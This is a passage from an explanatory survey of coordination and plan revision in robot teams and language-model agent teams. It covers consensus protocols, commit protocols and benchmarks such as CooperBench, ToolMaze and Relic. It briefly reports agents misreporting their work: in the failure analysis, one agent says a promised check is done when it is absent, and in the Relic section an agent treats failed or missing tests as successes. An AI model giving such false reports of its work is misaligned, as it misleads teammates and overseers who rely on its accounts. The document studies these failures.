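| Attempts | Delay | Different plans if B switches regardless | Different plans if B waits for both confirmations |
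|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s | 19.0% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 60 s | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 90 s | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Waiting for confirmations makes a split more likely whatever the deadline, because a lost confirmation keeps B on the old plan after the others have switched. Confirmations are more useful for deciding when to stop repeating the message. If B has no deadline and repeats the message until both robots have confirmed, it needs 1.4 attempts on average, or about 43 seconds.

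Each further attempt saves less than the one before. If a split loses the team 50 points, as in the earlier example of miscoordination, the second attempt saves 8.5 points on average, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.09. If every 30 seconds of delay loses 1 point, B should make two attempts and then go.

These figures hold only if the losses are independent. If B is behind a concrete wall, three attempts in 90 seconds may all fail for the same reason, so B would do better to move before trying again.

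The worst case is an opponent who chooses which messages to destroy. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyzes an algorithm by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch for this case. One member secretly picks a random whole number from 1 to *R*, the number of rounds, and includes it in its messages. Every member keeps an *information level*, which starts at 0. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), a member sets its level to one more than the lowest level it has heard of among the others. At the end, a member acts if its level has reached the secret number. Two members' levels never differ by more than one, so they disagree only if the secret number equals the higher level, which has a chance of at most 1/*R*.

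Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower risk. Repetition, which works well against radio noise, is a poor remedy for deliberate jamming. A team being jammed would need 500 rounds, or more than four hours at 30 seconds each, to reach the 0.2 percent risk that B achieved with three attempts.

### Request and confirm in STEAM

STEAM includes an exchange that creates a joint commitment before the team starts a new step. Tambe describes it as follows:

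1. The leader broadcasts a request to start the step and commits itself provisionally. If the team hasn't formed a joint commitment within a time limit, the leader broadcasts again.
2. The other members wait for the request. Then they take turns broadcasting that they have committed themselves too.
3. A member that has heard from everyone treats the joint commitment as in force and starts the step.

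An agent that has made the provisional commitment already has the usual duty to inform the others. This procedure would have kept the pilot that processed its orders early from flying off alone.

The exchange can't avoid the generals' problem. If C's confirmation reaches A but not B, A starts the new step while B is still waiting.

Pilots also skip the exchange when they think the team is already committed and the messages wouldn't be worth sending. A pilot assumes a commitment exists if the whole team has just finished a joint step and only one next step is available. It assumes there is none if it picked the step at random from several equally good ones, or if some members were busy elsewhere. Two pilots can judge this differently, so STEAM has a recovery rule for each mistake:

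- A pilot that wrongly assumes a commitment starts the step alone. When the others' requests arrive, it stops and goes through the exchange with them.
- A pilot that wrongly assumes there is no commitment waits for requests that nobody sends. When it receives messages that don't fit the step it is waiting for, it searches ahead in the plan to catch up with its teammates.

Both rules need a later message to reveal the mistake, so they shorten a split without preventing it.

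### Commit and consensus protocols

Databases have a similar problem when one transaction changes records on several computers, since either all of them must make the change or none. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe the classic solution, *two-phase commit*. In terms of a team, it works like this:

1. A coordinator asks every member to prepare for the change.
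2. A member that can do its part replies that it is prepared. From then on, it can't back out on its own.
3. If every member is prepared, the coordinator records the decision and tells them all to commit. If a reply doesn't arrive in time, it tells them all to abort.

With *N* members, this normally takes 3*N* − 1 messages, or eight for three robots. If the coordinator runs on the robot that proposed the change, two of those messages stay inside that robot, so the robots send each other only six.

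When an ordinary member stops responding before it has prepared, the coordinator aborts and everyone keeps the old plan. This is safe for a database, but it doesn't help robots whose old plan has already failed. The problem is worse if the coordinator fails after everyone has prepared. The others can't tell whether it decided to commit or abort, so they have to wait until someone repairs it, just as the helicopters waited for their crashed scout.

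The others could appoint a new coordinator, but the old one might still be working and only cut off by a broken radio link. Gray and Lamport point out that a standard textbook doesn't explain what a member should do when two coordinators both claim to be in charge.

*Consensus protocols* solve this by requiring a majority for every decision. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two conflicting plans can't both win. A group of 2*F* + 1 members can keep deciding when *F* of them fall silent, so three robots can tolerate one silent member and five can tolerate two. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) cites a classical result that agreement requires at least 3*B* + 1 members when *B* of them send false messages, so three robots can't tolerate even one such member.

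| Procedure | An ordinary member falls silent | The leader falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| STEAM's exchange | The leader repeats its request, and the step doesn't start | The others wait for a request |
| Two-phase commit | The coordinator calls off the change | Members that have prepared wait until it recovers |
| Consensus | A majority decides without it | A majority continues under a new leader |

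A consensus protocol prevents members from making conflicting decisions, but it can't guarantee that they will reach a decision. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee both if messages can take any length of time and even one member may fail. In practice, a protocol may stall while the network is bad and continue when it improves.

The silent member also doesn't learn what the majority decided. In Raft, a widely used consensus protocol from Ongaro and Ousterhout's *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (2014), the leader keeps resending its messages until the missing member answers. It then overwrites any entries in that member's record that conflict with its own. This can correct a robot's record, but it can't undo a trip the robot has already made. If A and C adopt a new plan while B is out of contact, the new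 plan must be safe whether B has stopped or is still following the old one. For example, A and C should keep the ramp clear in case B arrives with a panel.

### Who decides, and what if two members propose different plans?

STEAM leaves the choice of a new plan to the leader. A pilot that disagrees at first still follows the leader's choice, so the team doesn't split, but the leader may know less than the pilot that discovered the problem. In the theory behind the exchange, any member can prevent the joint commitment by refusing. The members might then negotiate, but Tambe left the negotiation method for future work.

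Without a fixed leader, two members may propose different plans at once. Suppose the leader, B, has fallen silent. A proposes to fetch the last panel, and C proposes to finish the building with three. In Raft, the members resolve this by electing a new leader and following its plan.

Each robot has one vote per election, and a candidate needs two of the three votes. If A and C become candidates at the same moment, each votes for itself and nobody wins. Raft makes this rare by having every member wait a random time, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds, before becoming a candidate, so one of them usually asks for votes before the other is ready. Ongaro and Ousterhout first tried ranking the candidates, but a lower-ranked one had to take over if a higher-ranked one failed, and it could disrupt the election by doing so too soon. They kept finding new problems with ranking, so they chose random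 waits as the simpler solution.

Each election has a number, which the leader includes in its messages. If B's radio recovers and B sends orders from election 4 when A and C have reached election 5, A and C reject the orders. B sees the higher number in their reply and steps down.

The new leader may also have to finish getting the old leader's plan chosen. In Paxos, an older consensus protocol, a new leader first asks a majority of members which plans they have accepted. Suppose A had accepted B's plan just before B fell silent. A and B are a majority, so the team may already have chosen that plan. If C becomes the leader and learns this from A, C has to drop its own plan and propose B's again. Otherwise B and C could each believe that the team had chosen their own plan.

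*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that protocols such as Paxos take no account of what a proposal means, so a team can use them to agree on a bad plan. For example, B and C could outvote A and assign it a trip that its battery can't manage. Two-phase commit prevents this because A can refuse to prepare. Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit combines the advantages of both protocols. It requires every member to be prepared, but uses several coordinators so that the failure of one doesn't block the team. It needs more messages than two-phase commit, but can be just as quick when nothing fails.

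Agents built on language models could discuss a new plan until they agree, but this may take too long. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another, and every message arrived. Only 41.6 percent of the 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate fell from 46.6 percent in groups of 4 to 33.3 percent in groups of 16, and most failures were timeouts.

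The agents used two small models. Qwen3-14B scored 67.4 percent and Qwen3-8B scored 15.8 percent, and stronger models might do better still. But an ordinary program can pick one of several equally good numbers every time. It therefore makes sense to let the agents argue about a plan and have a program count the votes and announce the result.

### Software agents that share files

Software agents often work on the same files or databases, but writing a new plan in a shared file isn't enough to ensure that language-model agents all change to it together. Halpern and Moses note that if processors share a memory and their knowledge consists of what is in it, anything they all know is common knowledge. Language-model agents don't meet this condition because an agent that reads a file keeps a copy in its context, the text it works from, and the copy stays the same when another agent changes the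 file. According to *S-Bus* (2026), popular frameworks such as LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI don't control which agent may change shared data, and they detect conflicts afterward if at all.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded an example on a live computer cluster. A repair agent had to find every service that was running a faulty version of its software and restore the right one. A release agent had to create a trial copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the release agent read the software version before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy was running the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the trial copy would have had the right version.

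Databases usually prevent such errors in one of two ways. With *locking*, an agent reserves everything it reads or changes until it has finished. With *optimistic control*, agents work freely, but an agent has to start over if someone has changed what it read. Both are slow when a task takes minutes or hours. CoAgent instead lets the agents repair their own plans:

1. It fixes an order for the agents at the start. The final result has to be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order.
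2. The agents work at the same time, and their changes take effect immediately.
3. When a change affects something that a later agent in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies that agent. The agent judges whether its plan still holds and redoes only the actions that depended on the old information.
4. If two changes happened in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and applies them again in the right one. Each change comes with instructions for reversing it.

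If the repair agent comes first in the order, the release agent hears that the software version has changed and corrects the trial copy.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten sets of tasks in which agents got in each other's way. Compared with running the agents one at a time, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, used 1.15 times as many tokens and came within 5 percent of the same correctness. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast, because agents often waited for each other. Optimistic control was slower than running the agents one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Agents with no coordination were fast but passed only 13 percent of the trials.

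CoAgent's guarantee holds only if a notified agent judges correctly whether the change matters. Agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, misjudged this in 5 percent of trials. The method also requires reversible actions. An agent can restore the old version of a file, but a robot that has driven to the charger can't recover the time and battery power it used.

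## How well do teams of language-model agents revise their plans?

Teams of language-model agents are still unreliable at revising their plans, largely because members lose track of each other's work. In tests with models from 2025, two coding agents that could share only messages succeeded about half as often as one agent doing the whole job. Newer teams can do better than a single agent if members also share their code and a task list and one member combines the results.

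### Who keeps the plan?

In many teams, a lead agent holds the plan and hands out the work. Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in 2024, is an early example. Its lead, the Orchestrator, writes down the known facts, some educated guesses and a plan in a *task ledger*. At each step it fills in a *progress ledger* by answering five questions: whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next and what that agent should do. A counter records how long the team has been stuck. When the counter passes a small limit, the Orchestrator works out what went wrong, updates the facts and makes a new plan.

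The helicopter company that kept waiting had no trigger like this counter, which responds to a lack of progress. But the counter depends on the lead's judgment. If a member wrongly reports success, the lead may think the team is making progress when it isn't.

In other teams, each agent gets part of the job and exchanges messages with its peers, and no agent holds the whole plan. CooperBench, a project that tests teams of coding agents, supports both arrangements. According to its code page, a team with a lead has a shared task list and a shared scratchpad for notes. The lead breaks the job into tasks, assigns them on the list, watches progress and combines the results. Other members can claim open tasks, and if two try to claim the same one at once, only one gets it. In a team of peers, each agent gets only one feature and an inbox for messages.

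### Two agents and two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents work together as peers. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source software libraries in four programming languages. Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same code. In one, an agent changes how a program saves images while its partner adds backups to the same process. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features to make sure the features were compatible. But their separate solutions for the two features conflicted in 77 percent of the tasks, so agents that ignored each other would probably make conflicting changes.

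The agents work at the same time in separate copies of the code. They can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's files. Afterward, a program merges their changes, and a small language model fixes trivial conflicts such as differences in formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that wrote both features. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. These tasks must have been easier than average, since pairs did so well on them. There are no matching figures for a single agent, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from coordination problems and how much from the difficulty of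 combining more agents' work.

#### Messages prevented collisions but not failures

Agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models, but it made no significant difference to success. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents only need to agree on who edits which lines to avoid a conflict, but to succeed they must also agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values to pass between their parts of the code. Robots A and B would have the same problem if they agreed on when each would use the ramp but then brought panels of different sizes.

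When an agent described its plan in the first turn, 29.4 percent of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. Agents' messages in runs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. The link between early planning and fewer conflicts held in seven of the eight difficulty groups, which suggests that easier tasks don't explain it.

The researchers read 50 failed runs closely and assigned each one a main cause.

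| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectation of the partner | 42% | An agent heard where its partner would add some code, then worked as if that code wouldn't exist |
| Broken commitment | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

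In the most common kind of failure, the agent had the information it needed but did not use it. BayesBeliefAgent's designers measured a similar gap between what an agent believes about its partner and what it does. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that their changes would conflict if the partner added both agents' code to its own branch. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part.

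A false report of success is worse than silence in one respect, because it discourages other agents from checking. C may ask about the fourth panel if robot B hasn't mentioned it, but has a reason not to ask if B says it has delivered the panel.

### What has changed with newer models?

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published results for GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks. This time, peers could also exchange code through Git, a program that records and merges changes. The last column shows success rates after outside researchers removed 183 tasks they judged faulty.

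| Arrangement | Success | Median time | Success without faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two peers with Git | 51% | 206 s | 59% |
| One agent | 56% | 230 s | 66% |
| Lead and member | 61% | 263 s | Not reported |
| Lead and member, without a formal message protocol | 62% | 246 s | 74% |

Pairs of peers did twice as well as in the original study, but this may be due more to the shared code than to the newer model. In a smaller comparison by CooperBench (2026), peers using GPT-5.5 without shared code passed only 13 of 48 tasks (27 percent), while a single agent passed 24 of 47 (51 percent), almost the same gap as with GPT-5. Peers with Git passed 28 of 50 (56 percent).

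Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the outside audit in *Relic*. In one faulty task, the instructions asked for two file formats and the hidden tests required a third. In another, the instructions and the tests used different names for the same setting. Removing such tasks raised every score but did not change the ranking. Du and colleagues were testing their own system on the same benchmark, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they list every fault they found.

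#### What the lead adds

A lead agent helps mainly by combining the team's work. Peers can copy each other's changes until both have the same feature and the other feature is lost. In a team with a lead, one agent is responsible for a version that contains both features.

The member typically finished after about two minutes, and the lead then spent another two merging and testing. The lead is a single point of failure, like the coordinator in two-phase commit. In 87 percent of the full team's failures, no tests could run, usually because the lead had submitted broken code.

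CooperBench also removed some of the team's tools one at a time on a sample of 50 tasks. The full team passed 62 percent of the tasks. It passed 33 percent without the scratchpad, 42 percent without the task list, and 70 percent without the formal protocol for requests and replies. CooperBench puts the noise in such tests at about 7 points, so a shared record fairly clearly helps, while the protocol may not have lowered the pass rate. The protocol did make the lead spend time chasing the member to mark tasks as done.

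The lead's advantage may depend on the program that runs the agents. With one called mini-SWE-agent, the team passed 58 percent and a single agent 56 percent, a difference well within the noise. The program originally repeated the whole task list before every step, adding about 17 nearly identical copies to an agent's context. When the researchers made it show the list only after a change, success rose from 50 percent to an average of 58. That gain is barely larger than the noise, but it is what one would expect from event-triggered communication.

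Other tests also have mixed results. *TeamBench* (2026) divides a job among a planner, an executor and a verifier with separate permissions, and finds that teams improve results when single agents struggle but worsen them when single agents already do well. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyzed *TeamBench*'s results for six models on 28 tasks. The full team passed 36.0 percent and a single agent with all the same information passed 31.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The original scoring had made the team look more than twice as good as the single agent, mostly because single agents often omitted the verifier's sign-off.

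*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) reports that coding agents coordinated with unfamiliar partners better than earlier methods did in a cooking game and a memory game. They did less well in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Weaker models scored lower, so the result holds only for the most capable ones.

### Can one agent revise its own plan?

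A team can fail even with perfect coordination if its members are poor at revising plans. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well single agents do this. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks in which an agent must call a series of software tools, for example to look up a share price, convert it to euros and send an email. The researchers made one tool on the agent's path fail, or several on the most complex tasks.

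The tool failures varied in two ways. The tool returned either an error message or a plausible-looking but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. The failure was also either temporary, so that trying again would work, or permanent, so that the agent had to find another route or recognize that none existed. The table shows how often, on average, nine models recovered after being warned that tools might fail.

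| | Error message | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| **Temporary failure** | 81% | 28% |
| **Permanent failure** | 38% | 18% |

Agents were good at trying again after an error message. They were much worse when they had to change the plan, and worse still when they first had to notice that something was wrong. So agents are weak at both monitoring and replanning, and a test that uses only error messages won't measure how well they monitor.

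Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of tasks when every tool worked, but only 6 percent when a tool silently failed by temporarily returning a wrong result. With the warning, its success rate under these failures rose to 28 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 7 to 43 percent. Both models could evidently spot some bad results, but they didn't use this ability without prompting. The researchers gave the warning only in runs where a tool did fail, so the results don't show how many needless checks it would cause in ordinary work.

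Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point rise in ordinary success but only a 5-point rise in recovery. Having one alternative route helped, but models wasted more calls on long tasks with many alternatives.

The result is relevant to teams because a teammate's mistaken report resembles a tool's wrong result. If a coding agent wrongly says it has added a check, its partner gets no error message. ToolMaze didn't test teams, but an agent that accepts a negative stock count from a tool will probably also accept a teammate's mistaken report.

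#### Revised plans that look worse but work better

It is also hard to judge whether a revised plan is good. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a store. The agent made a plan, tried each step and checked whether it had worked. After repeated failure, the agent could revise the plan once, either by continuing from the last successful step or by starting again.

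The researchers compared the agents' plans with plans based on human experts' notes. With GPT-5 nano, a small model, 60.6 percent of the steps in the human plans had a direct match in the agent's original plan, and 56.1 percent had a direct match in the revised plan. When the agent wrote its plans in a formal planning language, the share fell from 67.7 percent for the original plan to 59.0 percent for the revised one. Yet agents completed more of the steps in their revised plans and more of the tasks overall.

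The agent learned how the website worked by trying the first plan, and that knowledge could justify steps that a person wouldn't have listed. Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of a revision, just as similarity to the old plan was a poor measure of whether a revision kept earlier promises. Some of the improvement may also come from having a second attempt, so a fairer test would give another group of agents the same extra time with their old plans.

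Even when the agents received the human plans, they completed only 36.4 percent of the tasks. They clicked on things that changed nothing, tried to follow links that didn't exist and repeated actions that had already failed. A team that replanned after each of these failures would replace a sound plan because of poor execution.

### Is the problem planning or coordination?

A team may fail because it had a bad plan, carried out a good plan badly or followed several plans at once. Each problem needs a different remedy, but an outside observer may not be able to tell which one occurred.

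Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of language-model teams into 14 types in three groups:

- **System design:** for example, an agent doesn't follow its role or doesn't know when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent withholds information or ignores what a teammate has told it.
- **Verification:** for example, the team stops too early or checks only part of the result.

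According to *ToMAS* (2026), the taxonomy is based on 1,642 annotated runs from seven systems, and most failures come from faulty specifications and coordination rather than weak models. That conclusion depends on how people classify each run. If a planner gives an agent a vague role and the agent duplicates a teammate's work, the failure could count as either a specification problem or a coordination problem.

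Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, object that such taxonomies often describe symptoms and can confuse a bad plan with bad execution. They use separate language-model judges for different questions. One assesses the plan's quality, including whether a new plan deals with what triggered the change, and another assesses whether the agents followed the plan. If B's battery fails and the new plan still has B fetch both remaining panels, the robots could follow the plan exactly and still fail, and only the plan-quality judge would flag the problem.

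Jia and colleagues tested the judges on runs by a team in which a manager plans and delegates to a search agent. Together, the judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked, while a single all-purpose judge found at most 154. This task was easier than the failure attribution described earlier because the judges didn't have to identify which error decided the outcome. The judges also don't directly measure whether every member of the team knows which plan is in force.

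Experiments can separate coordination from ability more cleanly. In a later version of their paper, Khatua and colleagues looked only at tasks where each agent could write its own feature when working alone. In pairs, the best models still failed about half of these tasks, so a lack of coding skill can't explain the failures. Dividing the work can't explain them by itself either, because pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

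### Commitments that a partner can check

Khatua and colleagues trace many of the failures to promises that nobody could verify. An agent in a separate workspace has to trust its partner's report, and they suspect that models trained to be wary of unsupported claims find it hard to do so. They recommend replacing vague promises with ones that a partner can check. An agent could send the exact first line of a function, name the lines where it will insert code, or run a joint test before reporting that its work is safe to merge. Successful pairs sometimes did this unprompted, for instance by agreeing on line ranges and both confirming the split, but this was rare. The study didn't test whether requiring checkable promises would help.

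#### Declaring changes in advance

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested a strict version of the idea on 30 CooperBench tasks, running each three times. Before starting work, each agent had a written declaration of the parts of the code it would change. A program compared the declarations and, if they overlapped, made the agents work one after the other.

In the *fixed* version, everything in a declaration counted as reserved from the start. In the *flexible* version, an agent reserved only the changes it was sure to make. It could also claim changes it had listed as possible, but the program stopped it from editing anything else. Half of the tasks had conflicting features, according to the benchmark's labels.

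| Policy | Success on conflicting features | Success on other features | Runs with agents working in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work at once | 7% | 40% | 0% |
| Fixed declarations | 60% | 40% | 97% |
| Flexible declarations | 33% | 11% | 40% |
| Always work in turn | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The first two rows separate the effect of coordination from that of coding ability. Preventing interference raised success on conflicting features from 7 to 60 percent but made no difference to other features, where the remaining failures were presumably coding errors. However, the fixed declarations were so broad that the agents almost always had to take turns, so the team could have got the same results without declarations by always working in turn.

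The flexible version let more agents work at once but did worse overall, because it stopped 46 of the 90 runs. In 45 of those, the agent was trying to edit a file it had declared, but in a different place from the one it had specified. Programmers often discover mid-task that they need to change something else, and these agents had no way to ask for permission. Nikolaev proposes letting an agent amend its declaration and then checking again for conflicts. Members of Jennings's responsible teams could already propose changes this way.

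The tasks came from only seven groups of related features, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The main coding model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also inexpensive. A stronger model might write better code on its own, but it would still need a way to amend its declaration.

#### Rules that a program enforces

Du and colleagues' system, Relic, lets agents create the rules themselves. Suppose one agent keeps changing a shared interface, the part of a program that other parts rely on, and breaks its teammates' work. A member can propose a rule requiring a review of every such change. If the team adopts the rule, the system turns it into automatic checks, such as one that refuses a change that lacks a review or an up-to-date test. Members can later revise or retire the rule.

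Across ten software projects and three models, Relic's finished software fully met 19.8 percent of requirements, compared with 14.1 percent for a similar team that couldn't create rules. Relic also used more tokens, averaging 7.3 million per run compared with 4.3 million for the other team.

In another experiment, the researchers gave existing rules to new agents that had no memory of how the rules came about. The agents' software passed 25.4 percent of the tests of its behavior without any rules, 34.6 percent when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2 percent when the system also enforced them. Written rules therefore provided more than half of the benefit, but agents didn't follow them reliably enough to get the rest without enforcement.

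On CooperBench, Relic makes both agents confirm that they are submitting the same merged version of the code. This gives them something close to mutual belief about the result, because each can check that version directly instead of relying on the other's description. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary peers succeeded 13 times, a single agent 26 times and a pair using Relic 28 times. Relic made up for the loss from dividing the work, but its two-task lead over a single agent is too small to mean much. The Relic pair also had code reviews and joint tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agreed version or the learned rules contributed.

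Du and colleagues also report that Relic succeeded on 79.1 percent of the full benchmark after they removed the faulty tasks, compared with 74.4 percent for CooperBench's best team. But Relic used Claude Opus 4.6 and the other team used GPT-5.5. With the faulty tasks included, the two systems were almost level, at 63.0 and 63.5 percent on the tasks for which both had results.

Enforced checks can also catch an agent relying on old information about its own work. Du and colleagues attached a fixed set of rules to a single coding agent on 25 other tasks. The rules blocked 40 attempted steps. In 26 cases, the agent had changed its code since the last test and was about to proceed as if the old result still applied. The other 14 blocks stopped it from treating a failed or missing test as a success.
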